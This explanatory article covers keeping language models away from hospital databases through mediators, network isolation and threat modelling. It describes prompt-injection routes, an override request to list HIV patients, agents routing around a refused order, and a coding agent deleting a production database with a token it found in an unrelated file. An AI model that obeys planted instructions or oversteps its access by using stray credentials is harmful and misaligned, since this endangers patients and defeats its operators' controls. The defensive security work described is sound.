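# Keeping language models off the network of databases and clinical systems: how to build the barrier, test it and know its limits

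## Direct and mediated access: the terms and a worked case

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can answer a clinical question, write a query from a description of a database, or draft a drug order. The query and the order have no effect until another program sends the query to the database or files the order in the hospital's systems.

How much a model can do to a hospital's records or a company's data therefore depends on the software around it, which can be built in two basic ways. Under direct access, the model, or code that it controls, can open a connection to the data store or clinical system. Under mediated access, it has no such connection. Instead, separate software receives its requests, checks them and carries out those it allows. Engineers call this software a gateway, broker, proxy or tool server, and *mediator* covers all of them.

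### How text becomes an action

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a contract between model and application. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model picks among them. "The model never runs anything on its own." What it emits is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. A model that needs a patient's latest kidney result might emit this:

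```
{ "name": "get_latest_egfr", "arguments": { "patient_id": "1234567" } }
```

The application reads the two fields, runs its own code for that function and returns the output to the model as more text. The model receives the function's description and its result but not its code, so a password in that code doesn't reach the model unless the result contains it.

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, and the model responds with one or more tool calls. The application runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back. The loop ends when a response contains no tool calls, or when the model reaches a length limit or declines to continue. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, makes the same distinction between a model,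 which supplies language and reasoning, and an agentic system, which organises them around a goal with tools, memory and feedback. Most of its evidence comes from benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels, so much less is known about how these agents behave in routine care.

Every action an agent takes passes through ordinary code, and a barrier can be built into that code. Tool calls alone don't provide one. For example, Anthropic publishes a ready-made tool description for running shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. If an application runs those commands on a machine that has a database password and a network route to the database, the model has direct access, even though each command arrives as a well-formed tool call.

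Many applications now offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and other systems. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host (the application that runs the conversation), its clients, and the servers that provide the tools. Each client connects to exactly one server. In the specification's diagram, the server accesses the database, which makes it a mediator.

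A server can follow the Model Context Protocol's message format without doing a mediator's job. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return, but the people who write servers have to implement these requirements because the message format does not enforce them. One of the specification's example tools, `execute_sql`, takes a whole database query as a string. A server could offer this tool in the correct format and still run any query the model writes.

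A hospital's electronic health record (EHR) system holds patients' records and orders. Other software commonly reads and writes to it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data that HL7 publishes. FHIR divides a record into resources, such as an Observation for a laboratory result or a MedicationRequest for a drug order. Programs use web commands to act on resources: GET to read, POST to create, PUT to replace and DELETE to remove. In *Health Data Standards and Terminologies*, a tutorial from the US National Library of Medicine, a patient opens a phone app to list her medications, and the app builds the GET request without her seeing it. An app that ordered a drug would send a POST to the same system. The rights attached to the app's credential determine whether it may do so.

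### An assistant that proposes metformin

Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In some patients with poor kidney function, it raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill. Doctors therefore first check the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres.

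The US FDA (2016) required manufacturers to put eGFR limits on metformin's label. Doctors should obtain an eGFR before a patient starts the drug. It is contraindicated below 30, and the FDA does not recommend starting it between 30 and 45. Patients already on metformin need a new eGFR at least once a year.

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that reads one patient's eGFR and may propose a metformin order. The hospital accepts a new order only if the patient's latest eGFR is at least 45 and no more than 90 days old. The 90-day limit is invented for this example; the FDA's announcement sets no maximum age for the result that precedes a first prescription. The rule is also stricter than the label. Starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 is "not recommended", but the rule refuses the order outright and leaves no room for a doctor's judgement. A real hospital might send those patients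 to a doctor for a decision, but a strict rule makes it easier to follow how software enforces it.

| Latest eGFR | Age of that result | New metformin order |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 12 days | admitted |
| 45 | 90 days | admitted, at both limits |
| 41 | 12 days | refused, value too low |
| 62 | 140 days | refused, result too old |

The word "latest" is easy to get wrong. A patient whose eGFR was 62 eighty days ago and 38 yesterday fails the rule, but a program that searched the record for any result meeting both limits would find the 62 and accept the order.

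### The same request under both arrangements

A clinician asks whether this patient can start metformin. With direct access, the path looks like this:

*clinician → model's process, with database password and network route → EHR database*

The model writes a query for the patient's eGFR. Its process connects to the database with the stored password, runs the query and returns the rows. The model reads 62 and writes a second command, which the process runs, creating an order in the orders table. The hospital's rule appears only in the model's instructions, if at all. If the model picks the older of two results, misreads a date or obeys an instruction that someone planted in a clinical note (prompt injection), no other software checks for the mistake before it reaches the record. The password also gives far more access than the task requires. Removing one condition from the query would return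 every patient's eGFR, if the account has the rights.

With mediated access, the password and the route move to a different process:

*clinician → model's process, with neither → tool call → mediator, with credential and rule → EHR*

The same request now runs as follows.

1. The model emits a tool call for the patient's latest eGFR.
2. The mediator checks that the function is on its list and that this user may see this patient. It then sends a FHIR GET with its own credential and returns the value and its date.
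3. The model emits a second tool call, which proposes a metformin order.
4. The mediator reads the latest eGFR from the record again, disregarding any figure in the model's request, and applies the 45 and 90-day limits. This is an admissibility check, a test of whether the current state of the system allows the proposed action.
5. If the order passes, the mediator files it with a POST. If it fails, or if the check itself breaks down, the mediator files nothing. Engineers call this second habit failing closed.
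6. The mediator reports the outcome to the model.

*Kairos* (2026), an agent-control design that can hold an action until it passes inspection, requires the software to tell the agent about a refusal, because otherwise the agent may carry on as if the action had taken effect. Here, the assistant could then tell the clinician that the patient has a prescription when she has none.

Mediation has drawbacks. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, studied fifteen MCP servers, five of them from the company where Rodrigues works. One recurring design they describe routes all data reads through a single server. This gives the operator one place to enforce access rules, but it adds a network step to every read and requires some upkeep whenever the database changes. The added delay is small. They measured a median of 0.39 milliseconds over HTTP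 within one machine and estimate a baseline of about 30 milliseconds between machines. Their other complaint, that complicated queries fit awkwardly into such a server, is more serious. It matters less for the metformin assistant, which needs only two functions, than for a data analyst, who may need a query nobody foresaw.

### Three ideas from the 1970s

Putting one trusted program in front of the data also concentrates the risk in that program, because the mediator now holds the credential. Half a century ago, computer scientists worked out the requirements for such a program when the users were human.

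The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took the central threat to be a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can use programming as a tool for attack. Operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, much of it with unrestricted privileges, so a flaw almost anywhere could give the attacker everything. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs with what its user may do, down to the difference between reading and writing. He set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

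- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a check that an attacker can alter.
- It must always be invoked, for all programs, the operating system included.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing to show that it is correct.

All three requirements also apply to a mediator for a language model, and the requirement that it be small is still useful. *Agenra* (2026) describes a reference monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against rules installed for the user's task. Its core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. The proofs do not cover the compiler or the surrounding software, which must still be trusted, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that its operators left out. If they installed the hospital's limit of 45 but omitted the 90-day limit, a proven monitor would work correctly and still admit an order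 based on a three-year-old result.

"Always invoked" is the hardest of the three requirements to meet with agents. As *Kairos* points out, a monitor placed where the application dispatches tool calls covers only the actions that an agent declares. A script started by the agent can open a network connection without a tool call. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at the only way in or out of an isolated environment. A hospital's network likewise needs to block every route to the record except the mediator, or an agent could bypass it.

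A reference monitor controls what a program may access. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers what happens to data after a program has legitimately received it. The confinement problem is how a customer can give confidential data to a service it does not fully trust and stop the service from passing the data to anyone else. The service could simply write the data to a file that its owner collects later. It could also use less obvious methods, such as encoding the data in the bill it sends or varying its load on the machine so that another program can read the signal from the slowdown.

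Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close these paths, provided it also kept no memory between calls, but Lampson judged the ban quite impractical. He instead required that anything a confined program calls be either trusted or confined as well. In the hospital, the model is the service, the patient's eGFR is the confidential data, and the mediator is the trusted program. A web-search tool offered to the model would be neither trusted nor confined, and the model could send a lab result outside the hospital in a search phrase. An assistant that keeps notes from one patient's session to the next also breaks Lampson's condition that a confined program keep no memory between calls.

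In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience in the field and offered them as warnings more than absolute rules. One of these, complete mediation, means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They add that designers should be sceptical of reusing an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. Facts about patients change as well. If the mediator checks the eGFR in the morning and files the order in the afternoon, a new result can arrive in between. This is a split check, whereas an atomic check would test and file in one indivisible step.

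Least privilege means that each program and user has only the rights the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The metformin mediator has to read eGFR results and create one kind of order, so it does not need a credential that can delete records.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, guides how to write the mediator's list of functions. Saltzer and Schroeder advise listing what the system permits and refusing everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

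### Reach, read and change

These ideas leave the builder of a mediated system with three separate questions.

The systems a model can reach depend on the network routes and credentials available to its own process and to any code it writes. In the metformin case, the model should be able to reach only the mediator.

The mediator controls what the assistant can read through each result it returns. The assistant needs one patient's latest eGFR and its date. It does not need her psychiatric notes or other patients' results.

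The assistant should not change anything itself. It can propose one kind of order, which the mediator files only if the hospital's rule allows it.

These questions are largely independent. A model with no network connection can still read an entire database if its mediator offers `execute_sql` under an account with broad privileges. Another model might see only a single eGFR and still do harm because the ordering function files whatever it is sent. Reach should be restricted first, though, because limits on reading and changing hold only while every request has to pass through the mediator.

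## Deciding what the barrier must stop

A barrier that stops one kind of harm can be useless against another. Cutting a model's network connections, for example, does not stop it from making a mistake in a drug order that a clinician requested. Security engineers therefore start with a threat model, which lists what needs protecting, what could harm it and the path each harm would take. The paths matter most to a builder, because a barrier has to be placed on the path of the harm it is meant to stop.

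### Assets, sources and paths

A hospital wants its records to stay confidential, correct and available. In the metformin case, confidentiality covers the patient's whole file, including her eGFR, and every other patient's file. Correctness matters most for her drug orders, since a wrong one could lead to lactic acidosis. Availability concerns the whole EHR, because every ward depends on it. The assistant's job involves almost none of the data and systems it could damage.

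To write an entry, start from an asset, name something that could harm it, and trace the steps between the two, including each credential, network route and function on the way. One entry for the metformin assistant might look like this:

*referral letter with a hidden instruction → model → tool call for a metformin order → mediator → new order for a patient whose eGFR is 28*

A barrier could go at any of the arrows. The hospital could keep letters away from the model or have the mediator check the eGFR before filing anything, and doing both would be sensible.

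A threat model can also give a hospital reason to drop the project. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Work with kidney results and drug orders is sensitive and not low-risk. The guidance also recommends considering other solutions for repetitive work, and an ordinary order form with two built-in limits could enforce the metformin rule without a language model. A hospital that goes ahead anyway has five sources of harm to plan for.

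### Mistakes by the model

Even without an attacker, a model can harm a patient by picking the older of two results or attaching one patient's result to another patient. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports that its best system answered 77% of questions correctly, which it calls well below the bar for autonomous clinical use. Finding one patient's latest eGFR is probably easier than many of those questions, so 23% is a poor estimate of the metformin assistant's error rate. But even if the rate were 1%, a hospital making fifty requests a day would get an error every two days on average.

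Sometimes an agent completes its task in a way nobody wanted. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) calls such an agent an inadvertent adversary. Each of its tool calls is well formed and within its permissions, but together they do damage. The paper adds that agents may try another path when blocked. Suppose the mediator refuses a metformin order because the eGFR is 140 days old. An agent that also had a function for entering lab results could enter a new eGFR and resubmit the order. A builder who reviewed the two functions separately might approve both.

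Mistakes can also breach confidentiality through silent access, in which a medical agent opens protected information that its answer doesn't reveal. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) studies this in 22,000 trials for each model and prompt wording. The trials combine nine tasks and 100 patients with different ways of making the request, such as claiming an emergency, and four levels of instruction about access. One level tells the agent to gather everything it can with every patient-record tool, and another sets no boundary. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's replies would miss such a breach, so the hospital has to check what the mediator returned.

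### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker doesn't need an account on the hospital's systems to plant an instruction for the model (prompt injection). According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to put content in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will later retrieve.

For a hospital, the obvious carriers of injected instructions are web pages, which anyone can publish, messages to the clinic, which patients can write, and referral letters, which come from outside the hospital and may pass through several hands. A clinician who checks a letter first may see nothing wrong, because attackers can hide instructions in zero-width characters, file metadata or images, as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) adds that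 ordinary data tampering can lead to an injection. Someone who can alter one free-text field in a record may be able to steer every agent that reads it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never get a fix like the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the typed text as data whatever it contains. A language model has no built-in division between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and markers around outside text can make attacks harder. Filters for known phrases are weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

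*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tests how often such attacks work in medicine. The researchers wrote twelve scenarios and chose a bad recommendation for each, such as thalidomide for a pregnant patient with nausea or oxycodone for a tension headache. Each scenario ran as a six-turn conversation between a simulated patient and one of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In half the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. Some were tailored to the patient's story, while others cited invented guidelines or meta-analyses. Three repeats of each scenario per model gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

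At the fourth turn, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the controls (3.7%). At the sixth turn, they still gave it in 75 of the attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, and the other two models never refused. The researchers then tried a different version of the attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only the thalidomide scenario and five runs per model. It worked in 14 of 15 runs.

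The 94% success rate combines harms of different severity. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, warns that such rates can lump minor compliance together with serious clinical harm. In 45 of the 102 successful attacks in the study by Lee and colleagues, a model recommended red ginseng, which the clinicians on the team graded as moderate or high harm depending on the patient. Recommending thalidomide in pregnancy is much more harmful.

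More importantly for a builder, the study measured only the models' advice, since none of them could open a record or file an order. The attack also changed the user's own message, as malicious code in a browser might, whereas a poisoned referral letter would reach the model as a retrieved document. The result is good evidence that injected text can change a model's clinical recommendation, but the study didn't measure how often a letter would get a wrong order past a mediator.

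The *Systematic Survey* cites two benchmarks of agents with tools, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, in which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models. It also cites an evaluation of commercial coding agents that found success rates of 50 to 80%. These rates depend on the attack and will change with each new model. A builder should assume that some injections will succeed and ask what the model could then do. In the worst case, according to David C, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.

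The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Errico and colleagues adopt, is a useful test for data theft. An attacker can make an agent leak private data if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. But the test doesn't cover other harms. Text in a letter can cause the assistant to propose metformin for the wrong patient even if it has no outside connection.

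David C also reports a stricter rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had read an outside clinic's letter could no longer propose orders at this hospital. This would severely limit a general assistant but would not affect the metformin assistant, which has no reason to read letters.

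### Credentials within reach: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database.

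The agent had no credential for this, so it searched for one. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an API token, a string that programs use as a password. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's `volumeDelete` command in a single web request. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

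The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

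Crane is the only source for the routine task, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. Press coverage such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* largely quotes his post, so it adds little independent support. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central events: the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and the API carried out the deletion at once. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) shows that the API already deleted volumes immediately before the incident. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

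The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. But none of the narrower tokens he lists is restricted by operation, so a token created to manage domains in the production environment could apparently still have deleted the production database.

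Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards, when asked. More usefully, the agent quoted a rule that forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on a store of source code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a hosting company's API. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the surrounding systems, which seems right.

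The missing barrier was a network block between the agent's process and Railway's API, which would have made any token the agent found useless to it. The other remedies are weaker on their own. A confirmation step helps only if the agent can't complete it, and the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added to API deletions makes the damage reversible but doesn't prevent it. Crane addresses his demands to vendors, but PocketOS could have set up the network block itself. If the agent needed Railway for its staging work, a mediator could have held the token and offered only functions that act on staging.

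Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own Model Context Protocol server, which leaves no tokens on disk and offers a predefined set of tools, but overstates its protection in saying "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." The PocketOS agent could run commands and send web requests, so even with that server available, it could still have used an old token that it found in a file. The metformin assistant could likewise use the EHR's database password if it could run commands on a machine where someone had left the password in a backup script.

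### Altered models and packages

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds, so someone who can alter them can alter its behaviour. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* treats this as a separate danger from malicious prompts. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, and an attacker could use it to make a model recommend a particular drug. A hospital that downloads a model can't find such a change by reading its billions of weights, so it is safest to assume that the model might output any tool call at any time. Keeping letters away from the model doesn't remove this danger, because the harmful instruction is already in the weights.

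Packages, the ready-made software from which developers build applications, are a more familiar route. Errico and colleagues, who work for vendors in this market, list several real cases. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied an attacker on every message it sent. A package called `mcp-remote`, downloaded more than 437,000 times, had a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the machine that connected to it. A listing in the protocol's official registry offers little reassurance, because the registry requires publishers to prove that they own a code repository or web domain but does not require a review of the code.

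A bad package that runs beside the model has no credential, and a network block can contain it. If it runs inside the mediator, it sits next to the EHR credential and can skip the eGFR check. Anderson's requirement that the trusted part be small applies here too, because the hospital has to trust every package added to the mediator.

### Users who ask for too much

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its instructions and list all patients diagnosed with HIV. If the assistant can read every record and only its instructions forbid the list, the user can get it by persuading the model to disregard them. A nurse could get the same list with an innocent question if nobody had told the assistant which patients she may see.

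A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges steers into acting for them. ASD notes that the logs can look legitimate, since they record a trusted agent doing something it had the right to do. The mediator must therefore record the user's name with each request and check the user's own rights every time, as complete mediation requires. ASD warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up. A clinician who changes wards at noon, for example, should not keep her morning's access because her session is still open.

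These checks don't catch a clinician who is entitled to see a record and opens it out of curiosity, a problem hospitals had before language models.

### Which barrier meets which threat

The table applies five barriers to the metformin assistant. The network cut lets the model's process reach only the mediator. Fixed tools are the mediator's two functions. Database rights are the permissions the EHR enforces. The action check is the hospital's rule on eGFR and age. Human approval means a clinician confirms each order before the mediator files it. "Gap" marks a cell where the barrier does nothing against that threat.

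| Threat | Network cut | Fixed tools | Database rights | Action check | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake by the model | **gap** | return only the latest eGFR | prevent deletions | refuses if eGFR is under 45 or over 90 days old | may catch a wrong order |
| Prompt injection | blocks direct sending of data outside | keep letters and web pages out | prevent deletions | same refusals | may catch an unwanted order |
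| Credential the agent finds | blocks its use | **gap** | limit damage if that credential is narrow | **gap** | **gap** |
| Altered weights, or a bad package beside the model | blocks direct sending of data outside | limit each read to one eGFR | prevent deletions | same refusals | may catch an unwanted order |
| Bad package inside the mediator | **gap**, unless the mediator has its own egress filter | **gap** | limit it to eGFR results and metformin orders | **gap** | **gap** |
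| User who asks for too much | **gap** | check this user against this patient | repeat that check if the EHR knows who the user is | **gap** | **gap** if the same user approves |

The row for found credentials shows why the network cut comes first, since an agent that connects to the EHR with a stray password bypasses the mediator. The row for a bad package inside the mediator has the most gaps, and only the EHR's own permissions reliably limit the damage there. The package can read any data the mediator's credential can read, including every patient's eGFR if the credential allows it.

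Harm is still possible in cells without a gap. Suppose the model confuses two patients on the same ward and proposes metformin for the wrong one. Every automatic check passes, because the clinician is allowed to see both records and the wrong patient's latest eGFR is 62 and twelve days old. The checks also pass if an injected instruction asks for metformin for a patient who meets the kidney limits but doesn't have diabetes, because the hospital's rule doesn't test for diabetes. In both cases, the order goes through unless the clinician notices.

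The table leaves out the path by which bad advice causes harm, and this is the harm that Lee and colleagues measured. A false statement in a document can lead to bad advice even if the document contains no instruction. If the assistant reports an eGFR of 38 as 62, a clinician may enter an order based on that value in the EHR herself, and the order never passes through the mediator. The application can reduce this risk by displaying the eGFR and its date straight from the mediator, next to the model's answer, so the clinician can compare them before prescribing.

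## Cutting the network paths of the model and of the code it runs

On many networks, a computer can connect to almost any other machine unless somebody has blocked the connection. To isolate a model, an engineer blocks all connections by default and then allows only the few that the service needs.

Data crosses a network in packets, each marked with its destination's numerical address (IP address). A packet goes straight to a machine on the same network, but a packet for anywhere else goes first to a gateway, a router that passes it on. A firewall drops packets that its rules don't allow. An engineer can therefore stop a packet by removing the gateway or by dropping it at a firewall, and a careful engineer does both.

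### Isolating a model server step by step

The work starts with a list of every connection the service needs. For the metformin assistant, with invented addresses, the list might be:

```
allow   ward computers  ->  entry proxy     port 443
allow   entry proxy     ->  application     port 8080
allow   application     ->  model server    port 8000
allow   application     ->  mediator        port 8443
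allow   application     ->  login proxy     port 636
allow   login proxy     ->  10.20.0.5       port 636   (staff accounts)
allow   mediator        ->  10.20.0.9       port 443   (EHR's FHIR interface)
drop    everything else
```

A proxy is a program that receives a request and passes it on. A port number identifies one service on a machine. The application runs the agent's loop, so it sends text to the model server and hands the resulting tool calls to the mediator. The model server only replies to the application and never opens a connection itself, so a firewall that tracks connections can let those replies through and drop any new connection from the model server.

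Next, the engineer sorts the machines into zones, which are separate small networks. The entry proxy goes in an entry zone that faces the wards, the application and the model server go in an inner zone, and anything that must connect outwards goes in an exit zone. Engineers call the entry and exit zones demilitarised zones, or DMZs. Traffic between the wards and the model has to stop at a proxy, where a program can inspect or refuse it.

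The inner zone has no gateway, so if code on the model server addresses a packet to a machine on the internet, no router forwards it.

The engineer then adds an egress filter, a set of firewall rules for outgoing traffic whose last rule drops everything not already allowed. These rules should be set on the host, the physical machine that runs the model's software. Each program on the host often runs in a container, a package with its own files and network settings. Malicious code that took over a container could rewrite firewall rules kept inside it, but would have to break out of the container to change the host's rules. If an administrator later attaches the model server by mistake to a second network that does have a gateway, the host still drops the packets.

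Each exception names one address and one port, because a rule that allowed the hospital's whole range of internal addresses would include the EHR database. That broader rule would be easier and would keep patient data off the internet, but it would let a model with a stray password bypass the mediator.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens if the barrier breaks. To fail closed, the system should stop the model's containers as soon as a forbidden connection becomes possible, even though clinicians then lose the assistant.

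### University Hospital Bonn's system

Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at University Hospital Bonn in Germany in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*. Commercial cloud models would have required patient data to leave the hospital, so the team ran DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, on one server with eight graphics processors in the hospital's data centre. The system is now an official service at the hospital, which has more than 10,000 employees.

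Running a model locally doesn't isolate it. The server still depends on open-source packages, ready-made containers and the code that loads the model, and a flaw or a hidden program in any of them could let data out. Nowak and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker has already broken into part of the system.

The team's entry zone holds a proxy that accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The chat website and the software that runs the model share an inner network with no gateway. An optional exit zone holds what the team calls airlocks, which are narrow openings for connections the hospital needs. Firewall rules on the host apply to all traffic the containers try to send onwards. If forbidden outgoing traffic becomes possible, the system shuts the containers down.

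Logging in requires an airlock because Bonn keeps its staff accounts in a central directory, which the chat website has to check before letting a user in. The website sends the request to a dedicated proxy in the exit zone, and the proxy can connect only to the private addresses that administrators have entered. The proxy also checks the directory server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, so that another machine can't pose as the directory.

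Nowak and colleagues list five threats and their main defence against each. The last column below adds an assessment of what an attacker could still do.

| Threat | Bonn's main defences | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model files with hidden code that tries to send data out | inner network without a route; host egress filter | the code can read the prompts on the server |
| Malware in a package or container image | host firewall; monitoring of the isolation | same |
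| Data smuggled out through the login airlock | dedicated proxy; fixed addresses; certificate check | data could reach the directory server if that server is compromised too |
| Takeover of the chat website | hardened entry proxy; containers with few privileges; host egress filter | the attacker may read or alter chats |
| Theft of keys or login credentials from disk | secrets held in memory; read-only files; few writable folders | code that controls the running program may read its memory |

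The threat in the top row is program code inside a model file. Some file formats allow such code, and it runs as soon as the server loads the file. This is a different threat from altered weights that make a model give bad answers. A network barrier suits it well, because an attacker gains little from code that can read patient data but can't send it. None of the five threats involves a false answer or an instruction hidden in a document.

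The approvals also shaped the system. The board of directors provided funding and the formal basis for running it. The data protection officer asked for an assessment of the data flows and limited chat storage to 30 days. This matters because a local system's chat histories and logs are a new store of patient data. The information security officer required a live audit and a separate document on the architecture and its access controls.

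The works council, which represents employees in German workplaces, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that nobody collected statistics to monitor staff. The compliance department found that the hospital was a deployer of AI rather than a provider under the EU's AI Act, so it required staff to complete a training course before they could log in. The condition on monitoring could complicate a later move to agents, because a mediator has to record which user asked for which patient's data. A hospital would need to agree with its staff on who may read those records and why.

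In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the system for a week. They could choose from ten prepared prompts for tasks such as correcting, translating or summarising reports. The isolation monitor detected no outside connection. This is only weak evidence that the barrier would hold against an attacker, because the users were colleagues doing ordinary work and the server never handled more than two requests at once. The team's automated tests, which try to reach public addresses from inside the containers, are better evidence.

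The pilot showed that isolating the model doesn't prevent its mistakes. The radiologists reported critical errors, meaning false statements or omissions that could harm a patient if uncorrected. Of the 16 who used the prompt for drafting a report's conclusion, one saw a single critical error and two saw several. Users reported no critical errors for six of the ten prompts, although only two people tried the translation prompt. These are counts of users who noticed an error, so they don't give the share of drafts that contained one.

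### Is data from inside the hospital trusted?

The chat assistant in the Bonn pilot had no connection to patient records, but Nowak and colleagues suggest that the same network could also host agents. They argue that a local agent that uses only internal clinical databases "processes trusted data", which lowers the risk of prompt injection from outside. If an agent goes wrong, the egress filter blocks its outgoing traffic.

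The claim about outgoing traffic is sound for destinations outside the barrier. The claim about trusted data is flawed because text stored in a hospital's own database may have been written by outsiders. Referral letters and patient messages, for example, can carry injected instructions.

Isolation reduces the number of possible attackers. An agent that browses the web can read text from anyone, but an attacker can reach an isolated agent only by getting a document into the right patient's file. The attacker also can't see how the agent responded, which makes the attack harder to refine. Nowak and colleagues are therefore right that the risk is lower, but the data still can't be trusted.

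The egress filter does not help if the planted instruction is to do something inside the hospital. An unwanted metformin order travels from the application to the mediator and then to the EHR over connections that the firewall has to allow, so the mediator's check has to stop it.

A safer rule is to filter data by field type, because a free-text note from any database can contain an instruction and a field that holds only a number can't. The metformin assistant receives a number and a date that laboratory software produced, so the mediator can refuse anything that isn't a number or a date.

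### LLENS: an agent in a closed hospital network

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run an agent inside its closed network since 14 September 2026. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reads hospital manuals and attached files, runs code and returns finished charts and documents. Enda founded the company that co-developed the system's web application.

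The agent runs its code in a sandbox that can't communicate with the internet or the hospital network, except through interfaces that the developers prepared. The sandbox can't download packages, so the developers preinstalled the common ones, including tools for statistics, plotting, medical images and old Office files. Hospital manuals appear in the sandbox as read-only files.

The team also removed features that need the internet, such as web search. Speech recognition was a less obvious case, because browsers can send recordings to a cloud service for transcription. A doctor's dictation could then leave her computer without passing through the isolated server. LLENS avoids this by transcribing speech on its own host.

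Enda and colleagues are more cautious about documents than the Bonn team. They accept that the model may follow an instruction planted in an attachment. In one of their five demonstrations, the agent transcribes a scanned referral letter, which could carry such an instruction. They limit the damage by ensuring that an injected instruction can change only the user's own conversation and workspace, and the shared folders to which that user may write.

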